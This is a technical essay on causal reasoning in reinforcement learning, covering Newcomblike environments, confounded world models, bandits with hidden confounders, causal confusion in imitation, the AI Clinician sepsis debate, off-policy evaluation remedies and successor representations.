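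An agent doesn't need hindsight to choose an action, since it doesn't know the result yet, but hindsight may help it learn. Schulte and Poupart cite work by Sun and colleagues (2024), who used a causal model to work out what each recorded step would have led to if the agent had acted differently. They added these imagined steps to the training data, and their agents learned good policies faster.

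### Actions that nobody has tried

Pearl qualifies his "YES" because, in his view, predicting the effects of untried actions requires a causal model. In practice, agents often make such predictions. An agent that has tried doses of 10 and 20 milligrams can estimate the effect of 15 by assuming that similar doses have similar effects. But this assumption doesn't help it predict the effect of a different kind of action.

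Pearl illustrates such a case with two diagrams from Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments*. The variables are diet (z), cholesterol (x) and heart disease (y). Researchers can assign people to diets at random, but they want to know what would happen if they could set cholesterol directly. In both diagrams, diet affects cholesterol, which affects heart disease. The diagrams differ in one hidden common cause.

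| | Diagram A | Diagram B |
|---|---|---|
| Visible arrows | Diet → cholesterol → heart disease | Diet → cholesterol → heart disease |
| Hidden common causes | One of diet and cholesterol, one of diet and heart disease | One of cholesterol and heart disease, one of diet and heart disease |
| Do experiments on diet give the effect of cholesterol? | Yes | No |

For diagram A, the effect of cholesterol follows from experiments on diet in three steps.

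1. Diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol. Once somebody has set cholesterol, setting the diet as well makes no difference, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), do(z)).
2. Setting the diet cuts its links with both hidden causes. Nothing hidden then connects cholesterol with heart disease, so seeing a cholesterol level is as good as setting it, and P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | x, do(z)).
3. By the definition of conditional probability, P(y | x, do(z)) = P(y, x | do(z)) / P(x | do(z)).

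Putting these together gives

P(y | do(x)) = P(y, x | do(z)) / P(x | do(z)).

Everything on the right comes from the diet experiment. Suppose that 40 per cent of people on an assigned diet have low cholesterol and 60 per cent have high cholesterol. Suppose also that, of everyone on the diet, 4 per cent have low cholesterol and develop heart disease, and 18 per cent have high cholesterol and develop heart disease. If diagram A is right, setting everyone's cholesterol low would give a disease rate of 4/40, or 10 per cent, and setting it high would give 18/60, or 30 per cent. The diet experiment has therefore measured the effect of cholesterol even though nobody has set it directly.

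An agent can also use the result to predict how a new diet would affect the rate of heart disease, without waiting years for the disease to develop. If a short trial showed that the diet gave 80 per cent of people low cholesterol, and this diet too affected the heart only through cholesterol, the predicted rate of heart disease would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30, or 14 per cent. An agent that had learned only the values of the old diets could not make this prediction.

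If diagram B is right, the same figures could arise because 40 per cent of people carry a gene that lowers cholesterol and separately protects the heart, while cholesterol itself has no effect on the heart. Carriers have low cholesterol on this diet and a 10 per cent rate of heart disease, and everyone else has high cholesterol and a 30 per cent rate. The experiment would give the same results, but giving everyone low cholesterol would leave the overall rate at 22 per cent instead of reducing it to 10.

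Bareinboim and Pearl prove exactly when experiments on one set of variables suffice to find the effect of another variable, x, on an outcome. Unless passive records are enough on their own, two conditions must hold for at least some of the variables in the experiments. Those variables must affect the outcome only through x, and the effect of x must be computable after we remove every arrow into them from the diagram. Diagram B fails the second condition, so no algorithm can compute the effect of cholesterol from the diagram, passive records and diet experiments, however much data it has. Further assumptions, such as that all effects are linear, could still make the effect computable.

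Pearl concludes that a learner without a causal model cannot tell whether the actions it has tried are enough to work out the best untried action. Trying several diets helps a little. If diagram A is right, the formula must give the same answer for every diet, so different answers would rule the diagram out. Matching answers would not prove it right, because some people may have high cholesterol on every diet in the experiment, so it would never show how they respond to low cholesterol.

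### When the environment responds to the policy

So far, we have assumed that a policy affects the world only through the actions it selects. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study environments that also respond to the policy itself. They give the example of a company whose self-driving cars each choose at random every day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which a car has chosen, and the records show that careful driving reduces accidents enough to justify the longer journeys. The company then makes all its cars drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars never take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys take much longer than the experiment predicted, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

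Bell and colleagues call their model a Newcomblike decision process. It is a Markov decision process in which the transition and reward functions may depend on the policy π as well as on the state and action. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take one closed box, or that box and an open one whose contents it can see. A predictor has already filled the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the rewards are:

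| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 15 | 5 |

The predictor knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of any random choice the agent makes. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the closed box is full with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. For any fixed policy, taking both boxes is better by 5. But the average reward of the policy as a whole is

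p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Suppose a learning agent starts with p = 0.5 and earns 7.5 on average. It finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, so it does so more often. At p = 0.1 it earns 5.5 on average, and taking both boxes still earns 5 more. If it continues until p = 0, it earns 5, half of what it could have earned, even though it was right about the effect of its next action at every stage.

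Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest action value, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if an agent's action values become accurate whenever its policy settles down, and the agent increasingly picks the action with the highest value, then any policy it settles on is ratifiable. If some other action had a higher value, the agent would eventually discover this and change its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. An agent that stops exploring too early could keep taking one box, but only because it never learned how much taking both would pay.

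When the environment responds continuously to the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but an agent may never reach it. In another example from Bell and colleagues, a traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he expects to find the traveller. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest value never mixes evenly, so its policy can't settle. Agents that choose in proportion to a smooth function of the action values, and become greedier only slowly, did settle in experiments on a variant of this problem. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which even those agents never settle.

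These results limit what follows from the claim that online learning is causal. An agent in this version of Newcomb's problem meets Schulte and Poupart's condition, and its action values correctly give the effect of each action under its current policy. But choosing good actions by these values may not lead to a good policy. The clinic's formula for P(recovery | do(π)) averaged the recovery chances under each action according to the policy, and assumed that those chances were fixed. In a Newcomblike environment, the chances of each outcome under an action change with the policy, so comparing single actions cannot reveal the full effect of do(π).

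The result differs if the predictor foresees the action itself, even when the agent tries to choose at random. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent this version, because the reward depends only on the action. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6. An online learner would end up taking one box.

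But here the agent's records do not give the effect of its action in Pearl's sense. Whatever the predictor uses to foresee the choice, such as the program's code and pseudorandom numbers, is a confounder because it influences both the action and the contents of the box. If somebody set the action from outside after the predictor had filled the box, taking both would always pay 5 more. The agent has learned a correlation, and it earns more by following that correlation than by acting on the causal effect. Decision theorists disagree about which choice is rational, but the case shows that online experience does not always measure do(a).

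One remedy is to evaluate whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with 10 in the closed box when it is full and 1 in the open box. The predictor's accuracy α ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Taking one box more often raises the chance of a full box in proportion to 2α − 1, so it increases expected reward if 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent correctly took one box above that threshold and both boxes below it.

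However, Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. A car company would have to learn how drivers respond to its cars. It could have the cars drive carefully in some cities and more assertively in others, long enough for drivers in each city to get used to them. This would measure the effect of each policy, but every policy would need its own trial, and even small problems can have trillions of policies.

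## How hidden causes distort learning from recorded behaviour

The coach in the stands overrated shooting because the players in his records knew who was injured and he did not. An agent can make the same mistake about its own past behaviour if it plans with a world model that leaves out an input to its policy. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small decision problem called FuzzyBear.

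### A planner misled by its own experience

An agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. It sees which bear it is, then hugs it or runs away. Hugging a teddy earns 1, hugging a grizzly earns −0.5, and running earns 0. In a second version, the agent can also stay at home and earn 0.6. The best policy in the forest is to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, which earns 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay at home.

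Suppose that the agent plans with a model that predicts the reward from the sequence of actions alone. Rezende and colleagues call this a partial model. Such models are attractive when observations are images, because predicting every image along the way is slow and mostly concerns details that don't matter. The true value of "visit the forest, then hug" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But if the agent has mostly hugged teddies in the past, a perfectly trained model learns

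p(r | visit, hug) = Σ p(bear | visit, hug) p(r | bear, hug),

where the sum runs over the two bears and

p(bear | visit, hug) = p(bear | visit) π(hug | bear) / Σ p(bear′ | visit) π(hug | bear′).

The agent's old policy π is part of this prediction. A planner needs the interventional version, which leaves it out:

p(r | do(visit), do(hug)) = Σ p(bear | visit) p(r | bear, hug).

If the agent chose the right action for the bear 90 per cent of the time, nine out of ten hugs went to teddies. The model then predicts a reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 for visiting and hugging. If the agent was right 99 per cent of the time, the prediction is 0.985. The planner leaves home whenever the prediction exceeds 0.6, which happens if the agent was right more than about 73 per cent of the time. The model is therefore worse for planning when the recorded agent usually chose correctly than when it often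 made mistakes.

The agent's action values are correct, since it sees the bear and learns that hugging a teddy is worth 1. The model fails because it doesn't share the policy's observations, as it did when online learning was safe. More data from the same agent would not expose the error, because its hugs did earn 0.85 on average.

Collecting data from an agent that ignores the bear would remove the bias, but in a complex environment such an agent would rarely reach any interesting situations. Rezende and colleagues instead give the model a variable z that lies between the agent's internal state and its action. Everything the agent knows about the bear influences the action through z, so once we know z, the action tells us nothing more about the bear. The model learns how often each z occurs and what reward follows each combination of z and action. For a new policy ψ, the prediction is

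p(r | do(ψ)) = Σ p(z) ψ(a | z) p(r | z, a),

with the sum over z and a. This is an example of backdoor adjustment, a standard way of removing confounding.

One simple choice for z is the action the agent intended, before a random exploration step that sometimes replaces it. For the agent that is right 90 per cent of the time, the model learns the following:

| Intended action | How often | Chance that the bear is a teddy | Average reward for hugging | Average reward for running |
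|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Run | 1/2 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0 |

The planner correctly estimates that always hugging is worth ½ × 0.85 + ½ × (−0.35) = 0.25 and that doing what the agent intends is worth 0.425. Both are below 0.6, so it stays at home. The repair depends on exploration, because an agent that always did what it intended would have no data on hugging a bear it meant to run from.

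Predicting the intended action takes little compute, but using it as z limits which policies the model can evaluate. The model cannot be used to find the policy worth 0.5, because its inputs do not identify which bear is present. To find it, the agent would have to improve its policy in the forest and retrain the model on the new data. Using the agent's whole internal state as z would allow the model to evaluate more policies, but it would then have to predict all the detail that partial models are meant to leave out.

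Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for FuzzyBear and calculated the model that each would produce with unlimited data. The uncorrected model became more overoptimistic as the policy behind its data improved. The agent could always achieve the values the corrected model predicted. The corrected model was useful even with data from very bad policies, because the planner could choose the opposite of the intended action.

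They then trained models on an agent that visited the forest half the time and chose correctly there 90 per cent of the time. A policy trained inside the uncorrected model earned less than 0.6, though the model predicted more. A policy trained inside the corrected model earned 0.6, as predicted. In a small version of Pac-Man, searching with the uncorrected model also earned visibly less than searching with the corrected one. In a 3D maze where food appears at random on the left or right, the corrected model generated food in about half of its simulated walks, which is the right proportion, while the uncorrected model generated it too often. MuZero-style planners were less affected, partly because their value estimate for the first action alone is correct.

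### Why a gambler should record his intention

The intended action in FuzzyBear carries information about the bear, much as the casino gambler's intention revealed whether he was drunk. In the original version of the casino example, by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, the gambler's choice depends on whether a machine is blinking as well as on drink, and the casino sets these payout rates:

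| Gambler | Lights | Usual choice | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who play as they like win 15 per cent of the time on either machine. The law requires payouts of at least 30 per cent, and inspectors test this by sending people to machines at random. Both machines pay out exactly 30 per cent in the test, so the casino passes.

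Standard bandit algorithms, which try to find the machine that pays best overall, do no better than choosing at random here. But a gambler who is about to play machine 1 must be either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. In those situations machine 2 pays out 50 and 40 per cent of the time, or 45 per cent on average. A gambler who is about to play machine 2 would also win 45 per cent of the time on machine 1. He should therefore always switch from the machine he first intended to play, which triples his usual winnings.

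Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl express the rule as choosing the action a that maximises

E[Yₐ | X = x],

where x is the machine the gambler is about to play and Yₐ is what he would win by playing machine a. This is a counterfactual quantity when a differs from x, but the gambler can measure it. He has to stop before each play, note his intention and then choose at random.

With two machines, he could also combine the inspectors' figures with records of ordinary play. People sent to machine 1 at random win 30 per cent of the time. Half of them would have chosen it anyway, and that half wins 15 per cent of the time. The other half must therefore win 45 per cent of the time, since ½ × 15 + ½ × 45 = 30. He could not have worked this out from either set of records alone.

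In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard algorithm averaged about 150 fewer wins than the best rule would have produced. Adding the intention to its inputs reduced this shortfall to 11, and also using the records of ordinary gamblers reduced it to about 1. Most of the improvement came from treating the intention as part of the state. In a second simulated casino, ordinary gamblers won 40 per cent of the time on machine 1 and 15 per cent on machine 2. When machines were assigned at random, machine 2 was slightly better, with wins 37.5 per cent of the time compared with 35 per cent on machine 1. Going against the first intention was again the best rule, and won 45 per cent of the time on average.

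### Copying an expert

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, usually without any record of the reward. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that a perfect copy of a perfect expert can perform badly, so the effects of actions still matter when the learner only has to imitate.

One example uses drone films of motorway traffic. A learner can see each car's position and speed, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver used to decide how to accelerate. In the numerical version, the traffic situation z, the tail light l and the driver's acceleration x are each 0 or 1. The driver earns 1 for choosing x = 1 when z and l are equal or x = 0 when they differ, and earns 0 otherwise. The light is equally likely to be on or off in both traffic situations.

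The driver sees the light and always earns 1. In the films, drivers choose x = 1 half the time in both traffic situations, so a learner that copies them exactly chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average. More film doesn't raise that average, and neither does any other policy based on z, because z contains no information about the light.

The hidden light is a problem because it affects both the driver's action and the reward. If it influenced drivers without changing which action was better, the learner could match their average reward by copying how often they accelerated in each traffic situation. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner given only a causal diagram and the recorded variables can match the expert if and only if some set of variables it observes blocks every non-causal connection between the action and the reward. Copying always works when the learner observes everything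 the expert used.

A learner that meets this condition can match the expert without finding out what any action does, since it never sees the reward. Zhang and colleagues also describe a diagram in which a learner could work out the effect of every available policy from records that include the outcome, but may have no policy that matches the expert.

Imitation can also fail when the learner sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures of the windscreen and dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so accurately that the network may learn to brake only when it is on. When the network then drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing prompts it to brake. A network that cannot see the dashboard cannot use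 the light, so it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

de Haan and colleagues found this pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One version saw the car's recent path as well as the current scene:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error score in predicting the expert's actions | 0.834 | 0.989 |
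| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The extra input made the network better at predicting the expert but worse at driving. Recent movement shows what the driver has just been doing, and drivers usually continue doing it. In their own experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games. Networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action also predicted the expert better but played worse.

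De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which inputs influence the expert. They train one network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every subset of the inputs. They then try some of these policies in the environment and keep the inputs whose policies earn high returns. On the two control tasks, the method identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. On Pong and one other Atari game, it performed as well as a network that had never seen the previous action. They also tried asking the expert what to do in selected situations, which worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games. The method needs inputs that separate the relevant features, and they tested it only on problems they had constructed.

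Some researchers attribute these failures to covariate shift, a change in the mix of situations once the learner is in control. The two explanations are compatible, since the braking rule is harmless until the network starts driving. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. It calls the problem "a standing hazard" because each case has needed its own fix or expensive questioning of the expert. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports similar confusion in robots that learn a reward function from people's choices between behaviours, even with many comparisons.

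The dashboard and tail light cases call for opposite changes to the input. Hiding the dashboard improves the driving, while the learner trained on drone films needs more information. Either problem can be present even when the learner predicts the expert's actions with low error.

### Treating sepsis from hospital records

A program can't experiment freely on patients, so medicine has good reasons to learn from records. The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for a better policy in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

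The "AI Clinician" was trained on 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston. Its developers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to sort the blocks into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 for a patient who survived for 90 days and −100 for one who died. From the records, the developers estimated how often each action led from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected return.

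They then tested the policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, while doctors gave them 17 per cent of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to its recommendations. This is weak evidence that the recommended doses reduced mortality, because doctors may have used unusual doses for patients who were already more likely to die.

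Nobody had treated a patient with the policy, so its value came from off-policy evaluation, the estimation of a policy's return from data that another policy produced. Komorowski and colleagues used importance sampling. This method weights each patient's outcome by the ratio

(probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the doctors took it),

multiplied over all the steps. Patients whose treatment fits the new policy count for more, and the rest count for little or nothing.

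In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out a strange result in the original paper, where a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors did for most of the 500 models Komorowski and colleagues had built. Jeter and colleagues argued that the method learns mostly from easy cases. Doctors withhold drugs from the healthiest patients, so the estimate for a policy without drugs comes from those patients.

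A hidden cause can produce this result even with unlimited data. Suppose one state contains equal numbers of sicker and less sick patients. Doctors can tell which patients are sicker, but the records don't include this. The less sick patients recover 90 per cent of the time with or without a drug, while the sicker patients recover 70 per cent of the time with it and 40 per cent without it. Doctors give the drug to 90 per cent of the sicker patients and 10 per cent of the less sick.

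| | Estimate from the records | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the drug | 85% | 65% |
| Doctors' decisions | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Everybody gets the drug | 72% | 80% |

Doctors withheld the drug half the time, so importance sampling counts each untreated patient twice, but 90 per cent of the untreated patients are still less sick ones. The drug therefore appears to lower the recovery rate by 13 percentage points, although it actually raises it by 15, and a policy trained on these records would withhold the drug. A bias does less damage if the estimates still rank the actions correctly.

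Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the score for withholding all drugs came from the healthiest patients. They denied that their own policy benefited in the same way, because it would then have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This is a fair answer to the claim that the policy merely avoids treatment, but it doesn't rule out confounding, because hidden severity could still have affected the estimates for particular doses. Hidden severity would also tend to favour lower doses of fluid, which the policy did recommend.

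Komorowski and colleagues also reported that when simulated patients in their model were treated according to the doctors' policy, 22.47 per cent died, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data. This shows that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' policy. The uncorrected FuzzyBear model would pass the same test, because it is also accurate for the policy that produced its data.

Jeter and colleagues had built their own version of the AI Clinician, and it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this version could not show how the AI Clinician behaves, because it used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They added that their own system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed testing on current patients.

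Merging records into four-hour blocks can also hide whether an action came before or after a change in the patient. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one block, the summary may show a normal pressure together with a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warn that a program could learn from this that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues called the four-hour interval a compromise between the available data and the speed at which patients change. Researchers are still studying the choice of interval, for example in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025).

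*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) uses sepsis records from Boston to evaluate three rules for giving intravenous treatment, allowing for errors in the record of which patients received it. On a scale based on organ failure, where lower is better, always giving the treatment scored 62.1, a rule based on the patient's condition 65.9 and never giving it 68.6. The results suggest that allowing for these errors may change how the rules compare. But no trial of these rules provides a correct answer to check against, and the method needs assumptions about how the treatment patients actually received relates to the records.

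Newer systems also rely on offline evaluation. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses it to choose among treatments proposed by language models. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses experts' ratings of the possible treatments to examine how advice changes critical care physicians' choices. Such ratings can be used to detect bad advice without a model of what would have happened to past patients, but this depends on the experts being right about the effects of treatment.

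### What each remedy assumes

Adjustment is the most common remedy. If the records in the sepsis example showed who was sicker, an analyst could find the recovery rate without the drug in each group, 90 and 40 per cent, and average them to get the correct figure of 65 per cent. Bannon, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning*, explain that off-policy evaluation and estimating treatment effects are often the same problem, and that both usually need two assumptions. The recorded variables must account for every common cause of treatment and outcome, and every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment.

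The second assumption is harder to satisfy over long sequences of decisions. A typical patient in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 decision points. If doctors' choices had an independent 50% chance of matching a new policy at each point, only about one patient in 16,000 would have been treated according to that policy throughout, which is roughly one patient in the whole training set.

Bannon and colleagues describe an estimator that protects against some modelling mistakes. It combines a model e(x) of the chance that a patient with recorded variables x gets the treatment with a model f(x) of the outcome under treatment. Its average error is

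E[ (t − e(x)) / e(x) × (Y₁ − f(x)) ],

where t is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and Y₁ is the patient's outcome if treated. The average error is zero if either model is correct, so statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. It offers no such protection against hidden causes. If sicker patients are both more likely to get the drug and less likely to recover, the two factors in the formula vary together and their product doesn't average out to zero.

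An instrument is a variable that changes which action people take but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose patients arrive at random during the shifts of two medical teams, and one team gives the drug to 20 more patients in every 100. If 6 more of its patients in every 100 recover, the drug helped 6 of those 20, an effect of 30 percentage points. This calculation doesn't require any record of severity. It assumes that the teams treat similar patients and differ in no other way that affects recovery, which data alone can't fully verify.

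The estimate also applies only to patients whose treatment depended on the team. In the sepsis example, the figures above would arise if the teams disagreed only about sicker patients, but the estimated effect would be zero if they disagreed only about less sick ones. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) extends the approach to copying experts.

When no instrument is available, an analyst can report a range of possible values. In the sepsis example, 85 per cent of the untreated half recovered. Without the drug, the treated half could have recovered at any rate from 0 to 100 per cent, so withholding it from everybody would give an overall recovery rate between 42.5 and 92.5 per cent. This range is certain to contain the true value, but it is too wide to show whether the doctors' 78.5 per cent is better.

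Assuming a limit on confounding narrows the range of possible recovery rates. Suppose the treated patients' recovery rate without the drug would have been within 10 percentage points of the untreated patients' rate. Then withholding the drug from everyone would lead to recovery in between 80 and 90 per cent of patients, and would seem better than the doctors' decisions. But the true gap is 40 points, because only 45 per cent of the treated patients would have recovered without the drug. With a limit of 40 points, the range is 65 to 92.5 per cent, which is too wide to show whether withholding the drug is better. The analyst can still report that withholding the drug no longer seems better once the assumed gap reaches 13 points, and doctors can judge whether a gap that large is plausible. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe methods that use confounded records as a cautious starting point and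 then improve the policy through experiments.

A randomised trial removes confounding by letting chance decide the treatment. In the sepsis example, a large trial would show recovery rates of 80 per cent with the drug and 65 per cent without it, even if nobody recorded severity. This assumes that patients mostly receive the treatment they were assigned, that few disappear before researchers learn the outcome, and that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's recovery. Doctors who apply the result elsewhere must also assume that their patients respond similarly.

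A trial could compare the AI Clinician's policy with ordinary care by assigning each patient to one or the other. The trial would measure the effect of adopting the whole policy but would not show which of its doses were responsible. To detect a fall in mortality from 20 to 18 per cent by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 6,000 patients in each group.

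## What happens when the goal or the environment changes

Suppose that both drugs become expensive, and each clinic decides to count a dose as a cost worth 0.4 of a recovery. The patients respond to the drugs exactly as before. The action value of treating is now the chance of recovery minus 0.4:

| | Treat | Wait | Old best action | New best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic, mild | 0.40 | 0.90 | Wait | Wait |
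| First clinic, severe | 0.10 | 0.20 | Treat | Wait |
| Second clinic, mild | −0.30 | 0.11 | Wait | Wait |
| Second clinic, severe | 0.55 | 0.05 | Treat | Treat |

At the new price, the first clinic should stop using its drug and the second should continue. A doctor who knows the recovery chances can work this out before treating anyone at that price, but knowing only the policy "wait if mild, treat if severe" isn't enough, because both clinics had that policy and now need different ones.

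That doctor has to learn from new patients. Many model-free algorithms keep a running estimate of each action value and move it a fraction α of the way towards each new reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

With α = 0.1, the first clinic's estimate for treating severe cases starts at 0.50 and drifts towards 0.10. On average, the estimate falls below 0.20, the value of waiting, after 14 treated patients. An agent that averaged every reward it had received, and had already treated 1,000 severe patients, would need to treat about 3,000 more.

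An agent that had stored the old action values and knew which action incurred the cost could also have subtracted 0.4 from that action's value. This works because each patient involves only one decision. In a problem with many steps, an action value doesn't show how many later doses it is based on. An action with a value of 0.8 might lead to one dose or five, a difference of 1.6 at the new price.

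The environment can change too. Suppose a new strain of the illness cuts the recovery rate of treated severe patients in the first clinic from 50 to 15 per cent. If the clinic learns the new figure, perhaps from another hospital's report, it can replace one number in its model and recalculate. A doctor with only a policy would have nothing to compare the 15 per cent with. The recalculation relies on the other three numbers staying the same, so if untreated patients also fared worse with the new strain, the clinic would need their new recovery rate as well.

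### Storing where actions lead

An agent can store something between action values and a full transition function. The successor representation records, for each state and action, how often the agent expects to visit every state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, define it as

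M(s, a, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ],

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in state s′ at that step and 0 otherwise. The agent learns the reward R(s′) of each state separately and combines the two:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′).

A derivation in *Reward Bases* makes clear which changes this can absorb. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities under the current policy and r the list of rewards in each state. The list of state values, counting the reward in the present state, is

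V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr.

An agent given a new r needs just one multiplication to recompute its values, because the rewards enter only at the last step. Changing a single transition can make many entries of M wrong, because every term of M except the first depends on the transitions.

A rat is at a junction where the left corridor leads to box A, with 10 food pellets, and the right corridor leads to box B, with 1. With γ = 0.9 and one step in the corridor before the box, M(junction, left, A) is 0.9, so going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If an experimenter swaps the food and lets the rat taste what is in each box, a rat that uses the successor representation can update R and will go right.

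Suppose the experimenter leaves the food as it is but swaps the connections, so that the left corridor leads to B. She puts the rat in each corridor, and it learns where each one now leads. This corrects its entries for the corridors, but its entry for the junction still links left with A, so the rat goes left and finds one pellet. To correct that entry, it has to start from the junction again. A rat that had stored the single steps, from the junction to the left corridor and from there to B, could have combined them to work out that going left now leads to B.

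The successor representation also depends on the policy. If the left corridor ended in a fork and the rat had always turned towards A, its expected visits to the other branch would be zero. Fifty pellets placed there would add nothing to its estimate of the value of going left, even if the rat had tasted them. So the method works after a change of reward only if the agent's usual later choices are still good ones.

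Psychologists have tested people on the two kinds of change separately. In one experiment, 58 people learned short sequences of three stages, each sequence ending in a reward, and reported which starting point led to more reward. They then saw sequences that began at the middle stage. In some games the experimenters had swapped the rewards at the end, and in others the links between the middle and final stages. Either change reversed which starting point was better. Participants then compared the starting points again, without having seen either since the change.

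| What the participant stores | Rewards swapped | Links swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | Preference stays the same | Preference stays the same |
| Successor representation | Preference reverses | Preference stays the same |
| Full transition function | Preference reverses | Preference reverses |

People adjusted after both changes, but they adjusted more when the rewards had swapped and took longer to answer when the links had swapped. None of the three rows predicts this, but a mixture of the second and third does. People may rely on stored expectations about where things lead and do some slower planning when those expectations are out of date. A second experiment, in which people chose their own route through the rooms of a castle, supported the same conclusion. How people acquire these expectations is less clear. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*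 (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) used reaction times to compare learning rules.

### What rats learn about mazes and levers

Evidence that animals store more than a policy is much older. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats in a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found food only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12, after a single reward, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until they found food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

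A learner that stored only action values would have had almost nothing to store for ten days, and a single reward would have improved only the choices nearest the food. But the rats without food may have had some other reward, such as being taken out of the maze, since Ormrod (2008) points out that they too improved somewhat. She also notes that the third group later did better than the group that had always had food, which would be surprising if it had learned little in those ten days.

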